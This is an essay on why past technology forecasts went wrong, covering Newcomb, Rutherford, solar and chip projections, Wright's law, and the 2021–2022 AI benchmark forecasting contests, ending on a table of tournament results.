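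This case has no trend baseline because Newcomb had no series of measurements from which he could have projected a date. He knew that the inventor Hiram Maxim had built a machine that lifted itself off its rails. As far as he knew, Maxim had not followed up the experiment, and Newcomb took that as a sign that the difficulty was insurmountable. Langley drew the opposite conclusion from flights of his own unmanned models. Library of America (2013) reprints Langley's claim to have demonstrated "the practicability of mechanical flight" and his belief that a highway overhead would soon open.

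Newcomb's geometry is correct, but it leaves out speed. The lift on each square foot of wing grows with the square of the speed, so a machine twice the size needs to fly only about 41% faster. Newcomb himself wrote that a wing can bear any weight if it moves fast enough. His law also holds only for copies of a single design, as he conceded after Alexander Graham Bell pointed out that a builder could change it. The Wrights' 1903 machine had about 510 square feet of wing, five times as much as in Newcomb's example, and flew at roughly 45 feet a second through the air. Its engine burned petrol, as car engines already did, whereas Newcomb considered only steam and electricity.

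Glider pilots had already worked out how to stop. An aircraft without power doesn't fall straight down, because the pilot can keep up speed by descending and then raise the nose just above the ground. *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, the Wrights' own account, reprinted by HackerNoon, describes their plan to glide from the tops of sand hills and mentions the earlier gliders of Lilienthal, Pilcher and Chanute. Newcomb discussed none of these gliders in either essay.

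In his best-known sentence, Simon Newcomb wrote that the proof that "no possible combination of known substances", machinery and forces could carry men long distances through the air seemed to him as complete as any in physics. People who quote it tend to leave out his next point, that the answer might change with a substance a hundred times as strong as steel and some new form of force, or with a way of reversing gravity. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* also says he called the flying machine "a mechanical absurdity", but the phrase appears in neither the McClure's article nor the book. Neither contains the line, dated to 1902 in many collections, in which he supposedly called heavier-than-air flight impractical and insignificant.

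### Rutherford and the atom

On 11 September 1933, Rutherford told a meeting of the British Association in Leicester that hopes of power from atomic transmutations were "the merest moonshine", in the wording Nature printed five days later (Backreaction, *Advent calendar 23*, 2011). A longer version appeared in the Calgary Daily Herald that October, according to *Ernest Rutherford*, a collection of quotations. In it he says that bombarding atoms is a very inefficient way of producing energy, and that the knowledge might be useful some day, but "there is no indication of it yet". The newspaper's headline, "Power Flow From Atoms Impossible", was much stronger than what he said.

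Rutherford was talking about the method John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had used in his Cambridge laboratory in 1932, when they split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them from an accelerator. Each split releases about 17 million electronvolts, far more than the few hundred thousand that the accelerator gives one proton, but nearly all the protons miss. If each proton carries half a million electronvolts and one in a hundred million splits a nucleus, the accelerator uses about three million times as much energy as comes out. Backreaction compares the idea to making antimatter at CERN to fuel an engine, and calls Rutherford's remark perfectly reasonable in context.

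According to *The Central Role of Energy*, Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy had established by 1903 that the energy in atoms was more than a million times greater than that of any earlier known source on Earth. Rutherford had a reason to sound dismissive, because newspapers had been making extravagant promises. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* quotes one that announced, supposedly on his authority, that splitting the atom might multiply the world's electrical power 160 times.

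Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech and later recalled being annoyed by it. Soon afterwards he thought of a way around the problem. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever one struck it, those two could produce four, then eight, and after 80 steps there would be more than 10²⁴. Rutherford's calculation applied only to reactions in which an accelerator supplies every particle, and this one would not need an accelerator to supply those neutrons.

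James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory the year before, which gave Szilard one of the two facts he needed. Szilard still did not know which element would work, and Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann did not find the fission of uranium until the end of 1938. Rutherford was close to the truth when he said that there was no indication of practical use yet. His mistake was to extend a sound argument about proton beams to every way of transforming atoms.

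### Did bias cause these errors?

Newcomb is a poor example of someone who expected the world to stay as it was, since he thought the twentieth century might bring results more surprising than the airship. Today in Science History quotes him from The Independent as thinking it "quite likely" that natural forces would carry people between continents faster than a bird, although in the book he says only that this is "not impossible". He was pessimistic about flying machines because he believed that people almost never solve a problem on which their predecessors worked in vain, unless someone discovers a means that those predecessors had never conceived of. His model of such a problem was squaring the circle. The rule is reasonable, but he did not check whether the petrol engine met its exception, as it arguably did.

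His later conduct looks more like bias. Almost five years after the first flight, he still did not share the public's belief that aviation had made great progress, according to The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* (1908). He may have wanted to stay consistent with what he had published, although he may also have been judging commercial usefulness, which early aeroplanes lacked.

Wishful thinking is a weaker explanation. Wilbur Wright reportedly told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The story comes from a speech Wilbur gave seven years later, and a gloomy remark after a bad season is weak evidence. But if he said it, he was as wrong as Newcomb despite badly wanting to fly. Missing information better explains his error. The brothers' gliders had produced far less lift than they expected from published tables, and they had not yet built the wind tunnel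 they used to test wing shapes themselves.

Rutherford had a motive to rule out atomic energy. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he feared that people might release the atom's energy before they had learned to live in peace, so he may have wanted its release to be impossible. But a physicist without that fear would have reached the same answer by doing the same calculation for the same accelerator.

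In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke divided such mistakes into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has the relevant facts but refuses to accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, the decisive facts are still undiscovered and the forecaster does not allow for them. Clarke put Newcomb in the first group and Rutherford in the second, which fits reasonably well, since the materials for flight existed in 1903 and nobody knew of fission in 1933.

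Clarke's labels describe the mistake each man made but don't explain why he made it. "Nerve" suggests timidity, and nothing in Newcomb's essays shows that he was timid. The labels are also hard to apply before the outcome is known. In the 1901 article, Newcomb mocked an expedition, paid for by Congress, that had gone to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. He called it no more sensible than blowing up the water in New York Harbor to raise the tide. Enthusiasts thought this feasible too, and Newcomb was right to rule it out. Rule Forty Two's *Welcome to the Future* reproduces Clarke's list of inventions that people had long expected, which includes flying machines and telephones but also invisibility, teleportation and immortality. Someone with enough nerve to predict all of them would have been wrong about many.

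### What happens when whole sets of forecasts are scored

People remember Newcomb's doubts about flight but have mostly forgotten that he was right about the rainmakers. Famous mistakes are a biased sample of expert forecasts, and Muehlhauser (2019) complains in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on such anecdotes, with each side listing the hits or misses that suit it. A few researchers have instead scored every forecast in a collection.

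Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, assessed predictions by Americans, including people of Newcomb's time. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Expertise made little difference to accuracy. Predictions of change and predictions of no change did not differ significantly in accuracy. If forecasters had leaned heavily towards the status quo, their predictions of no change should have failed more often.

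The most closely studied list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges rate each forecast, and they judged that about 45% had come true. They rated the spread of computers in business and satellite broadcasts into homes highly, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives poorly. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, concludes from the book's wording that Kahn and Wiener probably expected 90 to 95% to come true.

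They had expected too much, the opposite of Newcomb's error. But a list of predictions can hardly show any other error, because it omits what the forecasters failed to foresee. The economist John Kay judges that the list overstated change in materials, transport, medicines and daily life, and that electronics was the one large area where a forecaster of the time would have underestimated it.

Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. He credits steady trends in capability and cost that were already visible in 1967. But Kay's point suggests that extrapolating trends was not always reliable. Someone who projected the recent pace of progress in transport or medicines forward from 1966 would have been badly wrong, so forecasters also had to judge which trends would last.

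Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) analyzed about 300 forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* and found that only the method and the time span significantly affected accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when something would happen, and experts were best at predicting whether it would. They also found that forecasters put events too late as often as too early. A 2012 extension raised the number of verified forecasts to 1,055, and New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that forecasts based on numerical trends again beat those based on opinion.

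Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, on technology and on other subjects such as population and energy. A forecast counted as a success if its timing was off by no more than 30% of the predicted span, so a 20-year forecast could miss by six years either way. By that rule, 152 forecasts (35%) succeeded, and 37% of the technology forecasts did.

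| Method | Forecasts verified | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 80 | 48% |
| Models | 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios | 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 16% |

The low score for experts comes almost entirely from one 1964 RAND study, so it may reflect that study's vague questions. One forecast was that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, which could describe the bazooka, introduced in 1942. Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's work, is not convinced by the comparisons with random guessing in either her study or the one by Fye and colleagues.

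Mullins also found that forecasts were too early as often as they were too late. That result leaves out the worst overestimates, because no one can measure the timing error for an event that never happens. A forecast of human hibernation, for example, counts as a failure but not as too early.

Forecasters report higher accuracy when they grade their own predictions. On his blog, Hinesight, the futurist Andy Hines puts his and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67% and says that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for himself. Albright's outside panel gave Kahn and Wiener a much lower score, though the predictions also differed in difficulty.

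All these collections tend to miss people who thought a technology impossible or too distant to be worth discussing, because such people often publish no date. Newcomb and Rutherford gave none, so neither could have entered Mullins's sample, which required a clear time frame. If someone had asked ten biologists about human hibernation in 1967, three might have named a year before 2000 while seven dismissed the idea without naming one. A later researcher would have found only the three forecasts, all too early, and missed the seven biologists who were right.

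## Forecasts that progress in solar power and computer chips would slow

People who forecast solar power and computer chips had decades of public figures to extend, whereas Newcomb and Rutherford had no such series of measurements. Anyone can therefore compare the solar and chip forecasts with a trend baseline and see how large the errors were.

### The solar projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mostly wealthy governments, publishes a World Energy Outlook every year. Its central scenario projects how much solar capacity the world will add each year. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes a pattern in these projections that the Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra had charted for several years. Yearly additions had grown by the time each new edition came out, but each edition projected that they would stay near their latest level.

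Business Insider reported the 2016 projection in the table below, and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported the 2018 projection.

| Edition | What the agency projected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 244 GW of solar capacity in total by 2030 | The world passed 244 GW in 2016 |
| 2016 | Additions of about 50 GW a year, levelling off from 2017 | About 75 GW in 2016 and 99 GW in 2017 |
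| 2018 | Additions falling to 90 GW a year by 2035 | About 135 GW in 2020 and 600 GW in 2024 |
| 2023 | Additions of 500 GW in 2030 | About 600 GW in 2024 |

When the 2018 edition came out, yearly additions had grown from about 30 GW in 2012 to 99 GW in 2017, doubling every 2.9 years. Seven more years at that rate would have brought them to about 530 GW in 2024, not far below the actual 600 GW. As with time horizons, the baseline depends on the period chosen. The world added only about 2.5 GW in 2007, and continuing the ten-year trend from 2007 to 2017 would have given well over 1,000 GW in 2024. A forecaster who expected growth to slow from its ten-year pace would have been right, but the agency expected yearly additions to stop growing and then fall.

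The IEA defends its scenarios by saying they are not forecasts. The New Policies Scenario, which it renamed the Stated Policies Scenario in 2019, projects what would happen if governments did only what they had already announced. If a government later introduces a new subsidy, that condition no longer holds, so the projection hasn't failed as a prediction.

This is a fair response to criticism of a single edition, but a weaker defense of the whole series. Governments kept changing their energy policies, so a scenario in which they stopped was never the most likely future, yet many readers treated it as if it were. The agency could also see each autumn that its previous projection had been too low.

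The rule about policies can't be the only cause either, because commercial analysts, who sell forecasts of what will actually happen, made the same kind of error. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the research firm BloombergNEF expected 124 to 157 GW of installations in 2021, and by 2021 had raised that range to 160 to 209 GW. Another firm, Wood Mackenzie, said in 2019 that additions would reach at most 120 to 125 GW a year through 2024, but they passed that level almost immediately.

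BloombergNEF grew out of a business that served clean energy investors, who would mostly have welcomed faster growth, so wishful thinking is a poor explanation for its low forecasts. Status quo bias fits better, although in the IEA's case the bias may come from its procedure. Forecasts that assume government policy will stay the same will show too little change, whatever the forecasters privately expect.

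In 2025 pv magazine reported on a peer-reviewed check of every edition of the same outlooks from 1993 to 2022. The check found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those of solar were far too low. Energy demand grows by a few percent a year at most, so a method that assumes modest change will usually predict it well. People also remember the solar forecasts because they missed by so much, but many forecasts for hydrogen and carbon capture were too high.

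### Wright's law

There was a better way to forecast solar costs, and it dates from 1936. Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, noticed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about the same fraction each time the total number built doubled. In its general form, Wright's law gives the cost of a unit as

*C*(*x*) = *C*₁ × *x*^(−*b*)

where *x* is cumulative output, *C*₁ is the cost of the first unit and *b* measures how fast cost falls. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). If that factor is 0.8, economists speak of a learning rate of 20%, which is close to the long-run figure for solar panels.

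Suppose solar panels cost $1.00 per watt when the world has made 10 GW of them, and the cost falls 20% each time total production doubles. They then cost 80 cents at 20 GW, 64 cents at 40 GW and 51 cents at 80 GW. The first 20% fall takes 10 GW of new production and the third takes 40 GW, so costs keep falling at a steady pace only if annual production keeps growing.

A forecast that wrongly assumes flat solar additions will also underestimate how fast panels get cheaper. At the end of 2017 the world had about 400 GW of solar capacity. At a steady 99 GW a year, it would have taken about 12 years to quadruple that to 1,600 GW, but it took about six. With a 20% learning rate, meaning that cost falls 20% each time capacity doubles, quadrupling capacity cuts the cost of panels by 36%. Anyone who assumed flat additions would have expected that drop to take twice as long, and could then have cited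 the expensive panels as a reason for flat additions.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six such rules on cost and production data for 62 technologies. They made forecasts from various past dates, using only the data up to each date, and compared them with what followed. Wright's law did best, closely followed by a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed fraction every year. The two performed similarly because production tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative output doubles every three years and each doubling cuts cost by 20%, cost falls by about 7% a year, and the two rules give the same forecast.

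Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, applied Wright's law to the whole energy system. They simulated many possible futures for each technology, adding random shocks based on how erratically its costs had moved in the past. They compared a fast switch to clean energy, a slow switch and no switch, and found that the fast one would probably save trillions of dollars, even before counting any benefit to the climate.

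They also collected 2,905 earlier projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020, taken from models used in climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. The cost actually fell by about 15% a year.

The weak point of Wright's law is that it doesn't establish causation. Building more panels may make them cheaper, or panels may get cheaper for other reasons and people then buy more. Nagy and colleagues found that past data can hardly separate these explanations when output rises steadily over time. The distinction makes little difference to a forecast that assumes the current path, but it matters a good deal to the claim that a faster switch would save money, because that claim depends on extra production lowering costs.

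### Expert judgement against simple models

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) directly compared energy experts with such rules in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They collected 25 sets of expert forecasts made between 2007 and 2016 and found six technologies with both expert forecasts and observed costs. For the same technologies, they produced forecasts with four models, some based on cumulative output and some on time, using only data up to a chosen past year. They then compared the expert and model forecasts with actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later.

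The experts and the models both gave ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain nine outcomes in ten if they are well calibrated. The models' ranges contained the observed cost much more often than the experts' did. CMCC, a research institute involved in the work, reports in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the models' central forecasts were also closer to the observed costs for five of the six technologies. The researchers warn against reading too much into this, since six energy technologies over one decade are a small sample and their costs are correlated.

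The models were also too pessimistic, with central forecasts above actual 2019 costs for five of the six technologies. The paper suggests that widespread policies and market changes had sped up the whole sector. So part of the experts' error came from a change that the earlier data did not show, and calling that part bias would be unfair. The rest is harder to excuse, because the experts did worse than a formula that used only past data. The experts' ranges were also too narrow. This is overconfidence, which can occur whether a forecast predicts slow or fast progress. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes the same fault in reviews of technology forecasts generally.

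Wind power is an even clearer example of a trend that sped up. Berkeley Lab, an American government laboratory, surveyed wind experts in 2015 and later found that costs had fallen below even their low estimates, to which they had given a 10% chance. For onshore wind, the learning rate over the preceding five years had been 35 to 46%, two to four times the historical rate. Extrapolating the long-term trend would also have missed most of this decline.

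Experts may do better when the question is closer to what they know. An engineer, for example, can judge how complex a turbine is without knowing how many turbines China will build. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation needs customising, then estimated its learning rate from the answers. For onshore wind, solar panels and solar thermal plants, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%.

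### The limits of optical lithography

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on the most complex chips would rise a thousandfold in ten years, to about 64,000. He recalled in 1995 that he had extended a line for another decade and had not expected the prediction to be very precise. In 1975 he lowered his predicted rate to a doubling every two years. Kressel, in a chapter for the OECD, says the trend, known as Moore's law, held for about five decades before it slowed.

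For much of that time, experts predicted that optical lithography would soon stop it. In this process, a machine shines light through a patterned mask and a lens onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, so the smallest detail it can print limits how small the components can be. Henderson (1994), in *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary*, interviewed more than a hundred people in the industry to find out why the predictions failed. They rested on a standard formula from optics:

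smallest detail = *k*₁ × wavelength / *NA*

Here *NA*, the numerical aperture, measures the size of the lens, and *k*₁ depends on the coating and on how well the factory controls the process. In 1977 experts took *k*₁ to be about 1 and *NA* to be at most about 0.167. They thought light with a wavelength much below 240 nanometres would be hard to use, so they put the limit at 240/0.167, or about 1.44 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). Below that size, manufacturers would have to switch to X-rays or electron beams.

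A bigger lens would have helped, but it also reduces the depth of focus, the distance within which the image stays sharp. Depth of focus is about 0.5 × wavelength / *NA*². Manufacturers wanted it to be three times the size of the smallest detail, which limits *NA* to 0.5/3, or 0.167. The 1.44-micron limit depended on this factor of three, which was only what customers were used to, although the limit looked like a law of physics.

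Customers learned to manage with a ratio of about one, which allowed an *NA* of up to 0.5, and Nikon and Canon found ways to make lenses with an *NA* that high. Better coatings and process control lowered *k*₁ to 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in laboratories. By 1994 the supposed limit had moved to about 0.2 microns, and experts expected the industry to replace optical lithography for its most advanced work within three or four years.

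SemiWiki calls X-ray lithography the chip industry's big blind alley and says it rested mostly on the false belief that light could not print features smaller than 0.25 microns. According to Henderson, IBM alone had spent over a billion dollars on it. In early 2002 an expert quoted in Optics & Photonics News' *A roadmap for optical lithography* said that "without some invention" that significantly changed optical lithography, the 45-nanometre generation of chips would need a new kind. Manufacturers reached that generation with optical lithography. Some put water between the lens and the wafer, which allows a numerical aperture above 1, and others printed the finest patterns in two passes. The forecast was not exactly wrong, but like the IEA's scenarios it was conditional on nothing new happening.

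Goossens notes in a conference abstract that by 2026 *k*₁ had fallen from about 1.00 to below 0.30 for the most demanding layers. With 193-nanometre light and an *NA* of 1.35, this allows details of about 43 nanometres or less, over thirty times finer than the 1977 limit.

These experts kept predicting that optical lithography, the status quo, would be replaced, which is the opposite mistake from status quo bias. They also expected extreme ultraviolet light, which eventually took over the finest layers, too early. Hogan reported in December 2002 that the industry expected its best machines to use this light, with a wavelength of 13.4 nanometres, by the end of the decade. Manufacturers did not use it in volume until about 2019.

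Henderson's explanation is that years of small improvements had left assumptions about lenses and customers unquestioned. This is still a kind of anchoring on the present, but on parts of the system rather than the whole. She adds that such beliefs can be self-fulfilling, because firms that expect a technology to reach its limit stop investing in it.

Claims that Moore's law itself is dead are harder to judge, because "Moore's law" can mean the number of transistors on a chip, their density, their price or the speed of the computer. These did not all slow at the same time, and progress on one of them stopped almost completely. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, had declared Moore's law dead by late 2021, and *The pace of progress 4 years later* notes that he still claims this.

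### Trends that did stop

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes each second. Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 33 megahertz in 1990 and 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, a doubling about every two years. Another ten years at that rate would have brought clock speeds to more than 100 gigahertz, but fast desktop processors in 2014 ran at about 4 gigahertz.

Heat ended the rapid rise in clock speeds. The power a chip uses for switching is roughly proportional to *V*² × *f*, where *V* is the voltage and *f* the clock speed. For decades, smaller transistors worked at lower voltages, so engineers could raise the speed without making each square millimetre hotter. By the early 2000s, transistors were so small that lowering the voltage further made them leak too much current when switched off. Once the voltage stopped falling, every increase in speed produced more heat.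 Intel dropped its planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in October 2004 and turned to chips with several processors side by side, so total computing power kept rising for work that could be split up.

People in the industry foresaw this. In February 2001, Pat Gelsinger of Intel told a conference of chip designers that, if nothing changed, processors would match the power density of a nuclear reactor within the decade. Anyone extrapolating the trend in clock speeds at that time could have known of a specific reason to doubt that it would continue.

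The top speed of aircraft stopped rising even more abruptly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*, a study of sudden jumps in past technologies, finds that the official record rose by an average of 16 miles per hour a year until 1955. In 1956 a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, raised it from 822 to 1,132 miles per hour. Including that jump, the record rose by an average of 129 miles per hour a year until 1965, when it stood at 2,070. At that rate, it would have reached about 3,500 in 1976 and almost 10,000 in 2026. The Lockheed SR-71 reached 2,193 in July 1976, and no crewed jet has officially beaten it since. Even if the record had risen after 1965 at only the pre-1956 rate, it would now be above 3,000.

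An observer in 1965 could have found two reasons to expect aircraft speeds to stop rising. First, air that piles up against a fast aircraft gets hot, and the heating grows with the square of the speed. The air reaches about 120°C at twice the speed of sound and about 330°C at three times, which is too hot for ordinary aluminium alloys, so Lockheed had to build its fastest jets largely from titanium. Jet engines also work less well as the air entering them gets hotter. Second, there was a lack of buyers. Ballistic missiles could deliver a nuclear warhead far faster than any bomber, and in 1961 the American government dropped its plan to deploy a bomber that flew at three times the speed of sound.

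Aircraft could fly faster despite the heat. The X-15, a rocket plane that a bomber carried aloft and released, reached 4,519 miles per hour in 1967. But it could fire its engine for only a minute or two, so airlines and air forces had little use for such a plane. In lithography, by contrast, chipmakers earned more money from each reduction in size and kept paying for the next one.

These reasons are easy to identify now, but an observer in 1940 could also have given a good reason to expect the aircraft speed record to level off. Engineers had worked out from basic physics that piston engines and propellers would not go much faster. They were right about propellers, but jets replaced them and the record kept rising. In 1977, experts could even quantify their reason for expecting optical lithography to stop improving.

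Forecasting that a trend will break therefore requires naming a cause and explaining why nobody will find or pay for a way around it. Gelsinger's warning came close to meeting that standard, because engineers were running out of room to lower the voltage, which was the usual remedy. The forecast of a 1.44-micron limit fell short because it depended on a lens size and a focusing margin that nobody had yet tried very hard to change.

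## The AI forecasting contests of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, began paying people to forecast the scores of AI systems on new and difficult tests. The forecasters had almost no past scores to extrapolate from, unlike the analysts who underestimated solar power, who had decades of figures. A year later, experts and superforecasters in a larger tournament answered questions about AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and pandemics.

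### Steinhardt's contest

Steinhardt used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

The MATH benchmark consists of problems from high-school mathematics contests and is not multiple-choice. Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper note in a 2023 post that the computer science undergraduates who tried it scored between 40% and 90%. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, up to professional level, and guessing gives a score of about 25%. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in a short video. The fourth benchmark measures robustness, meaning how often a system still correctly labels small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection after someone has altered them slightly to fool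 it.

*Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the rules for MATH. A result counted if a laboratory had published it in a paper or announced it officially by the deadline, even if nobody outside the laboratory could use the system. A result did not count if the system had been trained on the test questions.

Forecasters had to show how sure they were by giving a probability distribution for each score. Platforms of this kind usually pay by a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting what she believes. The logarithmic score, for example, is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. If she thinks an event is 70% likely and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3, or −0.61. If she exaggerates and says 90%, it falls to −0.76.

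| Benchmark | Median forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both above the range to which the forecasters had given a 90% chance. But the forecasters overestimated progress on robustness.

It is hard to say whether 12.7% was a slow forecast for MATH, because the record had stood at 6.9% since March 2021 and a single record gives no rate to extend. The benchmark's creators had found that accuracy rose very slowly as models got larger, and they wrote that substantial progress would need better algorithms. The forecasters still expected a good deal of progress, with medians of 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. In logits, the four steps from 6.9% are 0.67, 0.60, 0.53 and 0.88, a fairly steady climb, although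 the actual step in the first year was 2.61. People who simply expected little change would not have predicted a more than sevenfold rise in four years. Steinhardt had expected less progress than the forecasters did, and doubted that his own range for 2025 would have reached 50%.

MMLU had slightly more history, because there were scores for older models. GPT-2, released in February 2019, scored 32.4%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in July 2020, and UnifiedQA scored 48.9% that October. A straight line from GPT-2 through GPT-3 gives about 60% for June 2022, and one from GPT-2 through UnifiedQA gives about 66%. The forecast of 57.1% implied slower progress than either line, though two points make a poor trend. DeepMind's Gopher exceeded the forecast in December 2021, about ten weeks after entries closed.

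### Why the first forecasts missed

The size of the MATH miss depended heavily on timing. Google published Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on the day of the deadline. Until then the record was about 7%. If Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, and people might now cite the contest as an example of hype. But the forecasts for later years would still have been too low, because the forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025.

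Minerva used several methods that were new or little used when the forecasters entered. Google trained an existing language model on more technical text and kept the mathematical notation, which earlier collections of web pages had often filtered out. The model wrote out its reasoning before giving an answer. It also produced many solutions to each problem, and Google took the most common answer. This vote alone added almost 17 points. It helped because there are usually more ways to get a problem wrong than right, so wrong answers tend to differ from each other.

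A forecaster in September 2021 could hardly have foreseen that combination, so missing information explains the low median well, but it is a weaker excuse for the narrow range. Few people had tried the benchmark, and its creators had said that better algorithms were the way forward. The best score on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had already risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who kept 12.7% as her median could still have assigned a real chance to a jump.

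Unexpected investment explains less of this result than one might think. The largest version of Minerva had 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but it scored only about 7 points more than a version with 62 billion, which must therefore have scored about 43%. GPT-3, which OpenAI built before the contest began, had 175 billion parameters, so laboratories could already afford a model of the necessary size but lacked the method.

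The contest's design may have contributed to the errors. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions. Eli Lifland, who took part, later estimated a 40% chance that his MMLU range would have contained the result without the limit. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. The prizes were also small. Each benchmark had $5,000 for four years of forecasts and 60 to 70 participants, or about $20 per person for each forecast.

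Better pay and better software did not solve the problem. Steinhardt separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, who used a tool without the limit. In June 2022, Minerva reached a MATH score at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

AI researchers registered almost no forecasts, so nobody knows how they would have done as a group. Steinhardt believed that most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. A few remembered remarks like this, with no date or number attached, are weak evidence about a whole profession, though people now quote them as proof of complacency.

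### The second year

In July 2022, Steinhardt and his research group spent an hour forecasting the scores for June 2023. They extrapolated from past progress, listed easy improvements to Minerva, and allowed for the slowdown that often follows a big jump on a benchmark. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared the results with several sets of forecasts.

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
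| Record in June 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind median for June 2023 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Past progress in a straight line | 85.1% | 85.5% |
| Result in June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

Steinhardt calculated the straight line for MATH. The line for MMLU starts from the record of March 2022 and rises for 15 months at the rate he measured, 1.2 points a month.

Steinhardt's forecasts were much better than his informal guesses of the year before. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. Forecasts on the public site Metaculus were slightly better. He had also written down his reasons, and he later found that they included most of the actual sources of improvement. He had forgotten that new models would train on more data as well as being larger.

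Hypermind's MMLU forecast is the contest's clearest example of underestimated progress. By then there was a usable trend, and the median forecast was for less than a third of the progress that trend implied. It was even below the score of about 74.2% that Steinhardt had calculated for existing systems by combining Minerva's results in science and mathematics with those of DeepMind's Chinchilla in other subjects.

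A lack of information can't fully explain that error, since Steinhardt and the Metaculus forecasters had the same public facts. One person who took part in both this contest and the 2022 tournament suspected that Hypermind led poorly informed forecasters to guess too low by showing the current score next to the question. If he was right, this was the same anchoring that Samuelson and Zeckhauser found in their water question. Some of the forecasts may also have been left over from the year before.

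The same participant had abstained from the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did. In 2022, some people already had the most useful evidence about June 2023, and others could not have obtained it by forecasting more carefully.

Extrapolating the trend would not have been reliable either. It was almost exactly right for MMLU but would have overshot MATH by more than 15 points. The MATH "trend" was a single very large jump, and Steinhardt correctly expected slower progress after it, based on the history of other benchmarks.

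### The tournament on existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some were superforecasters and others were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons. Participants explained their probabilities and had incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). By the end, neither group had changed the other's views much.

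By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities the two groups gave to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress. QuALITY, the only new benchmark among them, tests whether a system can answer questions about long passages of text.

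| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

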